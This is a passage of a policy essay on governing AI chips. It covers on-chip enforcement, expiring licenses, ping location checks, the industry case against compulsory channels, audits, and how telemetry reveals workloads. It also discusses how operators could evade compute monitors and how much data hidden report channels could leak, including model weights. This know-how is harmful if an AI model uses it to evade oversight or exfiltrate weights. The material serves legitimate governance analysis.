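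The obstacle is the amount of computing required, because the developer has to translate the steps of an enormous computation into equations and prove that they all hold. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, even though work on blockchains has steadily improved them. Ansari notes that the researcher Yonadav Shavit also found them too inefficient at this scale. Shavit proposed that the two sides run their checks on a neutral group of computers that both trust, so sensitive records would leave the developer's site but go only to those computers.

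Even if proofs took less computation, they could show that a record has some property but not that the record is complete. A developer could prove a true statement about only half of its chips, so somebody would still need evidence from the hardware that no work was missing. For now, a signed verdict from a protected chip reveals as little as a proof does and takes far less computation, provided the recipient trusts the chip.

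### A rule enforced inside the seal

FlexHEG would put a second processor, called the guarantee processor, into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. In the strongest design, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way in or out. It can therefore encrypt outgoing data, stop a training run that reaches a limit, or keep model weights from going to a machine that lacks the same protections.

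If somebody opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit could also destroy the chip, for instance by burning out thousands of microscopic fuses.

In Dalrymple's original vision, such a chip would send out no governance data. It would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible for early versions. Nobody could justify that much trust in an untested device, so inspectors would have to examine some chips for tampering, and they would need a register of owners and locations to find them. The group still wants the basic functions to work without reports to any authority. Enforcement on the chip thus keeps data about its work out of the outgoing traffic, but a government would still collect data about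 the hardware by other means.

### Letting the permission travel inward

Monitoring requires everyone to report, because a regulator has to look through the reports of those who comply to find those who don't. A chip that enforces a limit makes this search unnecessary, because it stops work above the limit, and work below the limit requires no report.

A renewable license extends this to decisions that a chip can't make alone, such as whether its owner has passed an audit. The authority sends permission to the chip, which stops or slows down when the permission runs out. An owner who wants to cheat can block an outgoing report or an incoming order to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a license. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues regard expiring licenses as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

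Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a detailed version with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each AI chip. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as a switch that routes data. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizing body.
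3. If that body approves, it signs a license for this particular number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The fresh random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The block stores no secret, so a thief has no key to extract, whereas one stolen key can defeat a ping check. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

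In Petrie's main design, only the random numbers have to leave the chip. A variant replaces them with the block's identifier and a counter, and O'Gara and colleagues' licensing scheme ties each license to a chip's identity. None of this information describes the work the chip is doing. The authorizing body will usually want to know who is making the request, but the owner can supply this separately.

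If each license covers a fixed number of operations, even this small request lets the authorizing body estimate how much the chip's owner is computing, because a busy chip needs renewals more often than an idle one. Licenses that last for a fixed time would avoid this, but the chip would then need a trustworthy clock. Together, 10,000 blocks would also send 160 kilobytes in each round of requests, about 800 times the allowance for one ping exchange, which leaves more room for a hidden channel.

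The authorizing body also needs a basis for its decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence that auditors have already received. The chip's owner might then have to tell the auditors a lot, even though the chip itself would send very little.

### A rule for training runs above 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a government requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US order of 2023. A developer trains a model for 60 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for an H100. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, so they reach the threshold after

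10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

By the end, the run has used about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer must declare it. The government could check this with very different amounts of data.

| What leaves the chips | Amount over 60 days | What an observer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full logs of the calculations | About 5 petabytes | The order and size of the calculations, and from these much of the model's design and training method |
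| Hourly totals from each chip | About 14 gigabytes | How many chips ran, when they started and stopped, how busy they were and when they failed |
| One signed yes-or-no answer | A few hundred bytes | That this run crossed the threshold |

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of full logs per second, or one gigabyte per second for the whole cluster. These logs leave out the weights, but an auditor who wanted to confirm that the logs were genuine might also ask for snapshots of the chips' memory, which contain the weights.

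Hourly totals reveal a good deal about the developer's business, but they don't establish that the chips worked together on one model, because 100,000 chips that spent the two months answering customers' prompts could produce similar totals. The regulator would need further evidence.

A single answer reveals far less, provided the rule limits what the government can ask and how often. If the government could ask every day, the first "yes", on day 29, would reveal the cluster's average speed. If it could also choose the threshold, each answer would halve the range of possible totals. Starting from a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, ten answers would be enough to estimate the total to within about half a percent. The rule should therefore fix one threshold and allow one question per run.

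A "no" is convincing only if it covers all of a developer's chips. Otherwise the developer could split a large run into small ones or leave some chips out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose "compute accounting," in which the developer shows that its recorded work and idle time add up to the full capacity of its data centers and that none of the work was part of a larger run. The regulator would have to know which chips the answer covered, and therefore how many the developer had.

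With local enforcement, the chips would not have to send out even the "no". They could pause any run that reached 10²⁶ operations until they received a signed receipt showing that the developer had declared it. Smaller runs would produce no outgoing data, and developers would declare larger ones through ordinary channels. However, a faulty counter could halt an expensive training run.

### Readiness and cost

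Most of this technology is not yet ready for regulators to use. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Operation counters fit for governance, confidential checks of workloads, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG and embedded off-switches were all rated "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Location checks by software were rated "near-term". Regular location reports are therefore clearly closer to being usable than the designs that would reveal least about a chip's work.

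Ansari's rating of confidential checks may already be slightly too pessimistic. It relied partly on a 2025 statement that confidential computing on GPUs could not yet cover several chips at once, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now encrypt the links between them. A check on a large training run would still have to combine evidence from many thousands of chips.

Some parts of such a system already exist. As of 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing software that uses security features in existing processors to create signed records of training. In the basic version, an auditor still has to read detailed logs, so the records are hard to fake but not very private. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell security processors in enclosures that hold the top rating under a US government standard for cryptographic devices. An AI chip is harder to seal because its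 heat has to escape, and a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say how much each attack would cost.

Published costs are mostly calculations on paper. Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and compare this with the total capacity of an H100:

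share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / operations per second

By this estimate, encryption would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for the link to the host, 3% for NVLink and 11% for all traffic to the chip's memory. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead. Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 per block would be enough once engineers added defenses against attackers who disturb the power supply or measure it to extract secrets.

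Time may be a bigger problem than cost. Petrie and Aarne expect chip designers to need one to four years to build FlexHEG into their products, and AI developers another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace their older chips. They wanted the system in place by 2027, but even their shortest estimate, counted from their April 2025 report, runs to the end of 2028. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for the security work alone. Ansari adds that a hardware mandate works only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this may change before the technology is ready.

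It would be quicker to use parts that data centers already replace, such as network cards. These cards carry traffic between servers, can read a chip's memory and often have encryption circuits. A modified card could do some of the guarantee processor's work without any change to the AI chip, but an owner could remove it more easily than the guarantee processor.

### When the measurement is wrong

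Sending out only the verdict hides mistakes as well as secrets. A regulator with full logs can recheck them when something seems wrong, but a single "no" leaves nothing to recheck. The approach therefore depends on the measurement behind the verdict, and a developer could make even an accurate counter give a misleading result.

One way to evade a limit on training operations is to pass off the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data, so that the count restarts from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose either having an auditor inspect samples of the incoming data or making the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait between runs, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The wait keeps the data secret but would heavily burden honest developers who need fresh data. Inspection avoids that delay but shows an outsider some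 of the material that the design was supposed to protect.

A developer could also build one system out of several smaller models, each trained separately to handle certain kinds of input. The chips training one model cannot easily detect the others. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for basic facts about every training run and look for groups of similar runs. They also concede that measurements on a chip cannot check compliance with some rules. For example, a model that searches software for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

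The best remedy is to keep the detailed logs in sealed storage at the data center. Investigators would open them only after an incident, or after a delay long enough for the secrets in them to lose value. Petrie and Aarne discuss both options, and also suggest running improved checks on old logs, so that a cheater would have to worry about future checks as well as current ones. Keeping the logs makes a yes-or-no answer much easier to accept, with little risk to confidentiality as long as the storage stays sealed.

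### Who controls the enforcer

A guarantee processor needs access to the work on a chip to check it. Less data leaves the building, but the monitor sits much closer to the model weights than a landmark server would. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the risk of a leak grows with the number of chip components that a monitor can read. A user who cannot audit the firmware would have to trust its author with everything on the chip.

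Licenses add a different danger because the chips depend on a licensing key. According to Petrie, a thief who copied the key could unlock every chip that relied on it, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable those chips. He recommends dividing control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places, and issuing licenses that last for days so that a network failure does not stop the chips immediately. These precautions help against thieves but do less for a country that has to rely on a foreign licensing body. Ansari expects many states to reject such an arrangement because it would give chip-producing countries power over everyone else's infrastructure.

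Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose reducing the danger by requiring several governments to approve each new rule and by always letting chips do some harmless work, even without a license. Chips could also verify their owners' claims without enforcing anything, which would give no government a new means of coercion.

Updates are the hardest part of the problem. A FlexHEG chip might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, and any such update could make the chip report to the authorities. Dalrymple's original design would have permanently ruled this out. The group now doubts that early versions could do so, because engineers would need an exact definition of a forbidden report and an error-free bottom layer of firmware from the start. They conclude that chips without forced updates would best protect the owner's privacy. But the example design from CNAS includes forced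 updates because an owner who wants to cheat could otherwise keep an old version with a known security hole.

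## The case against a compulsory channel

Opponents of compulsory reporting want the law to require nothing of the chip itself and would leave the search for smuggled chips to inspectors and investigators. A chip with no governance function needs no forced updates to protect that function. These opponents reject a channel that the chip's owner cannot refuse, but few of them object to all outgoing data. Nvidia, for example, offers its customers monitoring software.

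Opponents of a compulsory channel argue that attackers would exploit it and that foreign customers would stop trusting US chips. They also say that nobody has tested the technology at scale and that isolated data centers could not take part. Opponents often present these arguments together, but some are much stronger against remote control of a chip than against a short location report.

### A way in for attackers

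The best-known statement of this case is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published in August 2025. He called built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Engineers normally give a system several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring it down. A remote off-switch in every chip would be a single point of failure, and Nvidia's GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models.

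This is a strong argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a ping check, because a chip that only signs random numbers has no shutdown function for an intruder to trigger.

Mark Dalton applied the argument to location checks in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, published in November 2026. The protected part of the chip that signs the replies is meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator, and Dalton argues that a network path into it would defeat that purpose. He also notes that CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Software would be cheapest but least secure, while new hardware would be most secure but would not help with chips already in use. CSET chose firmware, which Dalton regards as the least bad option.

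Dalton overstates the danger for chips that support attestation. These chips already sign replies to outside verifiers, so a ping check needs no new connection, though it may need new firmware in the chip's protected area, which is very sensitive. Some chips covered by export controls lack this area, so their makers would have more to add.

Dalton's other concern is the landmarks, of which a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500. Attackers could flood them with traffic or interfere with network delays. Extra delay would cause false alarms but would not produce false locations. An intruder who controlled a landmark could do more harm by approving chips that were somewhere else or copying the records of chips that had answered.

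Rohlf (2024) pointed out that a government could try to defeat a mechanism by buying many chips, extracting their firmware and looking for mistakes. If it found a software flaw that all the chips shared, it could cheaply defeat the mechanism on every one. Extracting a separate key from each chip with special equipment would cost far more. Flaws are also hard to fix, because the people holding the chips may not want to install the repairs. Rohlf concluded that a mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value.

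Rohlf's argument about evasion also matters to honest users. If smugglers can bypass a mechanism, honest users are left with the extra code and any flaws in it, while the government loses the benefit that justified the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that old chips could keep such flaws for years. Although the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, a manufacturer might well put the same firmware in chips sold at home.

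Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip as a warning. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze discovered a flaw that let users forge the data the government needed and keep their conversations encrypted. The Center mistakenly says the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the government's back door. Clipper is therefore a better example of Rohlf's problem than of an intruder using a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also points out that a ping check, unlike Clipper, would not expose anyone's communications.

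### Suspicion abroad

China has already accused Nvidia of hiding a back door in its chips. In the summer of 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged security risks. It demanded documents about the alleged back door in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centers to comply with US export controls, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the accusation more than once, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

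The regulator claimed to have information about the back door but did not publish technical evidence that it existed. Nvidia denied that it did, but outsiders cannot verify the denial because they cannot inspect most of the firmware. Opponents of a mandate can still cite the episode, because it shows how easily a government can raise such a suspicion and how hard it is for a chip maker to disprove it. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, so a tracking function was already a realistic possibility. If the law required one, Nvidia could no longer reassure customers that its chips had no such channel. It would have to convince them that the channel did only what the published protocol described.

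The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body, fears that this would cost its members business. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, released on March 3, 2026, SIA president John Neuffer warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

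That is plausible, but the Chinese case is weak evidence for it. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on US chips anyway, while a cloud company in Malaysia may care more about price and performance. The Action Fund argues that not having a compulsory channel could drive away more customers, because the US may block sales to whole regions if it cannot tell which chips have been smuggled.

### Feasible in private, untested in public

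Neuffer also called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Other trade associations wanted the technology validated on a global scale before it became compulsory. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. To get around this, CSET suggests that companies could choose their own verification methods at first, and BIS could require particular ones after a testing period.

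Foster, the bill's Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia was much less doubtful in private. He is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and he said in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed with him.

In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in his discussions with Nvidia, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that the account comes from one lawmaker and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm it. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

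The magazine had asked Nvidia in October whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly, but said that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, which bears on whether tracking is needed rather than whether it would work. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power. Even the low end of Epoch's range is well over a tenth.

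Nvidia weakened the industry's case further when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the US. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a new compliance chief would answer to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

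The new policy is partly consistent with Reber's post. Reber accepted monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to, and Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off. But he was defending "optional software features, controlled by the user," and a company that must install the software to keep buying chips has little choice. Nvidia can no longer credibly argue that compulsory reporting is unacceptable in itself. It could still argue that customers can negotiate with a supplier, or leave it, more easily than they can escape a law.

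Neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's experience with cooperative customers proves that the technology can catch smugglers, so Neuffer's word "untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible."

Foster's plans also support the fear that tracking will lead to control. He intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a license check before the chip could connect. He had already told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act's limits on kill switches would not prevent Congress from passing such a law later.

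### Data centers without a connection

Some data centers are "air-gapped," meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Their operators accept the inconvenience because it leaves an intruder on the internet with no direct way in. A rule that required every chip to respond to a distant landmark would force these sites to give up that protection, and trade associations have raised this objection to the Act.

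This objection is decisive against a universal ping requirement, but not against the Act, which also accepts audits and owners' declarations. According to the Action Fund, the declarations come from US-headquartered companies, or their subsidiaries, that keep secure control of the chips. Opponents of a compulsory channel would let everyone use audits or declarations instead.

An isolated site could also use part of the ping method without going online. An inspector could bring a small computer, connect it inside the building and have each chip sign a fresh random number. The inspector would leave with a list of chip identities and signatures. The operator would still have to trust the inspector's computer, or supply one that both sides had examined.

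### What the substitutes reveal

None of these methods requires the chip to send data to a distant recipient, but some give the recipient more information than a signed ping does. Video calls are another possibility, although CSET does not yet consider them secure enough.

| Method | What the recipient can learn | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed ping | Chip's identity, when it was online, its greatest possible distance | Who uses the chip, and where an unplugged chip is |
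| On-site audit or inventory | Exact address, number and types of chips, layout, wiring, security measures, perhaps customers' names | Whatever happens between visits |
| Video inspection | Whatever the camera shows, and the operator's answers | Anything out of view, and convincing replicas |
| Owner's declaration | Whatever the rule requires the owner to state | Mistakes, lies and employees who deceive the owner |

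An auditor can tell from the network cables which chips can work together, and therefore roughly how large a training run the site could support. Power and cooling equipment shows how much the site could expand. If the auditor also asks for purchase records to explain a missing server, the visit may reveal suppliers, prices and customers.

In return, an audit leaves no permanent channel for a remote attacker to use. But the auditor's notes are still stored on a computer, and a dishonest auditor with access to the machines could plant a device in one. An occasional visit may be safer than a regular ping for a company that mainly fears remote attacks, but a company that wants to hide the size and layout of its cluster would probably prefer the ping.

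### Relying on the owner's word

An owner's declaration can reveal very little. A cloud company might state only that all its exported chips remain at approved sites under its control, and the government could ask for details if it had doubts. This keeps customer names and layouts inside the company and also works for isolated sites.

The argument for trusting US-headquartered companies is that their staff and assets are within reach of American prosecutors, whereas a shell company overseas may have vanished by the time investigators arrive. But a US headquarters doesn't guarantee an accurate declaration. If the allegations in the March 2026 smuggling case are true, a compliance officer at the US manufacturer could have signed a false declaration without knowing it.

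Relying on these declarations could also add to resentment abroad. If American cloud companies only had to certify their chips while foreign competitors had to accept inspectors or pings, the competitors would bear more of the cost and disclose more information.

### Audits and the time between them

An auditor does not need to examine every chip. If 500 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, a random check of *n* entries on the inventory has roughly this chance of finding at least one gap:

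1 − 0.95ⁿ

About 60 checks give the auditor a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. If only 50 chips are missing, the auditor needs nearly 600 checks for the same chance, so small thefts are much harder to find.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognize a genuine chip. The replicas and moved serial-number stickers alleged in the March 2026 case were meant to defeat this kind of inventory. Having each sampled chip sign a random number would catch a replica. It would also bring back a governance function that some opponents wanted to avoid, although the signature would go to a person in the room rather than off-site.

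Even a perfect audit shows only where the chips are that day. If visits come once a year on a known date, a smuggler who moves the chips the next day has almost 12 months before the next inspection. With random visits averaging one a year, there would be about a 39% chance of a visit within the first six months. Pings can shorten this gap to hours or days, but they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests combining the methods, using ping timing as a first line of detection and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

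The Chip Security Act would not necessarily make audits unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version approved by a House committee in March refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but this reading is straightforward. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment out before the auditors came, or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Nuclear inspectors make visits at short notice for this reason. The quoted wording would still allow the Commerce Department to require surprise visits in its regulations.

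Opponents who prefer audits because they want to protect secrets may not welcome surprise audits. A week's notice gives an operator time to cover a customer's equipment, move sensitive documents and arrange an escort, but it also lets a dishonest operator conceal that chips are missing. Inspection treaties have rules for protecting secrets during visits, but a surprise audit would still usually expose more than a signed ping.

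## How much the permitted data can reveal

All sides agree that model weights and training data should stay out of governance reports, but they disagree about what a recipient could work out from the remaining fields. A chip gets hotter when it works harder, so a long series of temperature readings may show what kind of work it is doing, even though a single reading contains no trade secret. How much a rival or a spy could learn also depends on how often each chip reports and how many chips' reports they can combine.

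### Identity and location

A single ping reply reveals little beyond the chip's model and rough location, but replies from a whole fleet can hint at its owner's plans. Suppose 20,000 chips of the newest generation start replying to pings from the same area in March, and 80,000 more join them by September. A rival would learn that someone there is building a cluster large enough to train a leading model, and could estimate its cost from chip prices. If all the chips stopped replying on the same day, the rival might guess that the owner had disconnected the site from the internet to protect something valuable.

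Much of what chip identities and locations would reveal about a large commercial data center is already public, because companies announce their sites and the buildings are visible in satellite images. Reporting this data would do more harm to an owner that has kept a site secret, such as an army or an intelligence agency. But even a complete record of identities and locations shows nothing about how a developer trains its models.

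### Power, temperature and utilization

Health telemetry does depend on the work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how much it reveals about that work. They read nine routine counters once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models. The counters included power, temperature, utilization, memory in use and traffic on the host link. Their 1,404 runs covered AI training, inference (running a finished model to answer users) and other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

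Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, misclassifying about 3% of the other work as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. When they tested the software on a GPU model that was new to it, it was still more than 99% accurate on undisguised work.

Rahman and Tajdari call this telemetry privacy-preserving because nobody has to look at the weights, the training data or the code. The label is reasonable if a regulator only wants to know whether a chip is training a model. But a rival with the same readings could see when a developer began a training run, how often it was interrupted and when it ended, which would help the rival predict the developer's next release.

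Memory readings can also hint at a model's size. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a single chip using only 20 gigabytes can't be holding all of it. The hint is often weak, because developers split large models across many chips and their software may reserve most of a chip's memory in advance.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the model itself. They ran eight published language models from four families on an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU, and recorded its power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes. They made 100 recordings of each model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Within the two families with more than one model, it correctly identified the number of layers or attention heads, basic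 features of a model's design, in every test. Accuracy fell only slightly when other programs ran on the same GPU.

The experiment shows that someone with detailed telemetry could recognize a known model, for example to find out which public model a company is using, but not that they could work out an unknown design. The classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained to recognize, and the largest had about three billion weights. A leading developer's unreleased model wouldn't be among those models, and it runs on many chips at once.

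Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should turn this telemetry off for security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided between customers. The researchers suggested letting only administrators read the power and temperature sensors. Both suggestions were meant to protect customers from each other, but they also count against including power and temperature in a compulsory report. Nvidia's own service collects both measurements. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes the service as streaming telemetry to give a real-time view, but does not say how many readings Nvidia receives per second.

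Traffic counters can leak information too. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that identified a neighbor's language model from the amount of data crossing the host link. In the paper's own experiment, which used texts from made-up authors, an attacker with an ordinary account on a shared Nvidia A100 read the power of the whole GPU and used it to infer a person's age from private text that a model had processed earlier. The attacker needed repeated requests to the same session, calibration runs and practice data from other people, none of which would be available to someone who only receives governance reports.

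The fastest measurements came from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier identified the work as training, inference or non-AI with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. It did nearly as well with only one reading in 256, which is still about 39,000 a second. No proposal for regular reports comes near that rate, so this result is weak evidence of what such reports would reveal.

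It matters more for inspections. Gargiulo and Kulp favor an outside probe because a dishonest owner can forge the readings that software takes from the chip. But an outside probe also collects far more detail, so an auditor who installs one has to protect its recordings much more carefully than a list of hourly temperatures.

### What slower readings still show

Averaging removes some of these clues. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements from GPUs running language models, includes three versions of the Qwen3 model with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Average power was 493 watts with the smallest model and only 516 with the largest. The rate at which power rose and fell differed more, from 78 watts per second with the smallest to 48 with the largest. Reporting only averages would therefore hide most of the evidence about size.

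Average power readings could still reveal something about which model a GPU is running. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicted a GPU's average power from public details of the model and the chip. When the GPU processed work in batches, the typical error was at most 3.4%, even for types of GPU left out of the training data. A spy could reverse the method and rule out models whose predicted power was far from the reading. That would not separate the Qwen3 models very well, because their average power differs by less than 5% between the smallest model and the largest.

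Average power reveals much more about how busy a service is. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* measurements, the lowest readings on a single GPU were near 120 watts at one request every two seconds and about 600 watts at eight requests a second. A competitor with hourly power figures could therefore track a company's customer demand, even without knowing which model the company was running.

Hourly figures can also reveal training. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a large, steady industrial load at hourly resolution, often for weeks or months, while inference varies with demand. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers with a similar result. Training ran so close to its peak power that the operators had room for only about 3% more equipment,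 compared with 21% for inference.

A regulator who suspects cheating needs faster readings. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a whole facility. Their method found at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

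The limit on averaging follows from simple arithmetic. If a cycle repeats *f* times a second and the meter averages over *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that survives is

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

For a cycle of exactly one second, half-second averages keep 64% of the swing. One-second averages keep none of it, because each reading covers one full cycle, so all the readings are the same. For cycles close to one second long, one-minute averages keep at most about 0.5% of the swing.

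| Measurement | Readings per second | Result | Match with governance data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine counters on the chip | 1 | Training or not, 98.2% accurate | Close to routine telemetry, much faster than hourly reports |
| Power and temperature on the chip | 7 | Family of a known model, 89% accurate | Faster than a report would need |
| Simulated power of a whole facility | 2 or more | At least 96% of undisguised training runs | Possible with a special meter |
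| Probe on the power cables | 10 million | Training, inference or other work, 97% accurate | Only during an inspection |

Slow readings therefore hurt the regulator more than the spy. A spy usually watches a company that has no reason to disguise its work, so hourly averages may be enough. The regulator has to catch an operator who may be hiding a training run. Kimpson and colleagues found that the best disguise they tested would escape their meter on 13% of days, but in small-scale tests it made training take roughly two to four times as much computing. An honest developer would hardly use that much extra computing to confuse a spy.

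### Usage totals

Added up over a training run, the chips' usage totals give a rival a rough idea of the model's size. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The rival doesn't know the number of weights and the number of training tokens separately but can guess how they are related. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first published in 2024, uses the common rule of thumb that a developer who wants the most capable model for a given amount of computing trains on about 20 tokens per weight. The total number of training operations is then about 120 times the square of the number of weights.

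The training run in the earlier example took 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which under this rule suggests a model with about 1.3 trillion weights. Developers often use more data per weight to make a model cheaper to run, and at 100 tokens per weight the same total suggests about 590 billion weights. The estimate is even less certain if the model uses only some of its weights for each token. The rival would therefore have only a range, but that range would be useful in deciding how large to make its own next model.

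### Network layout and workload details

A report on network layout shows which chips exchanged data. O'Gara and colleagues say this can help a regulator check a developer's claims about the amount of computing and the techniques used in a training run. The same information would help a rival. If groups of eight chips exchange data constantly and larger groups only occasionally, the pattern suggests how the developer divided the model among the chips. That choice affects how efficiently a cluster trains, and developers put a lot of work into it.

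The experiments described above focused on power and counters, so it's less clear how much a rival could learn from a layout alone. A regulator can avoid much of the risk by asking for less data. For example, to enforce a rule about cluster size, it needs only the number of linked chips, which reveals far less than a map of their connections.

Workload details are the most sensitive data, even when they contain no text or weights. Many large models contain specialized sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies in which researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which experts had handled each token. So a log of a model's internal steps can expose what customers wrote, as well as how the developer built the model. This strengthens the case for sending out only a result.

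### What a size limit protects

Someone who controls the firmware could also replace a report's stated contents with stolen data. As with ping replies, the size and number of the reports limit how much data could leave this way.

Suppose each chip sends a signed report of 120 bytes every hour:

120 × 24 × 365 = 1,051,200 bytes, or about 1.05 megabytes a year

A model with one trillion weights of one byte each would fill a million megabytes. One chip would need about 950,000 years to send it. If 100,000 chips each sent a different part, they would need about 9.5 years. That is longer than the three years calculated earlier for ping replies, because the model here is twice as large and the reports are shorter.

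The length of the signature greatly affects how much data the chips can send. Many current signatures take 64 bytes, but those designed to withstand quantum computers are much longer, and one standard version, ML-DSA-65, takes 3,309 bytes. Using it would lengthen each report to 3,365 bytes, and the same 100,000 chips could then send the model in about four months.

Continuous telemetry would remove almost all of the protection. If each chip sent nine counters of four bytes every second, the fleet would send more than 300 gigabytes a day.

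| Report from each chip | Total from 100,000 chips in a year | Time to send one trillion bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 bytes every hour | 105 gigabytes | 9.5 years |
| 3,365 bytes every hour | 2.9 terabytes | 4 months |
| 36 bytes every second | 114 terabytes | 3 days |

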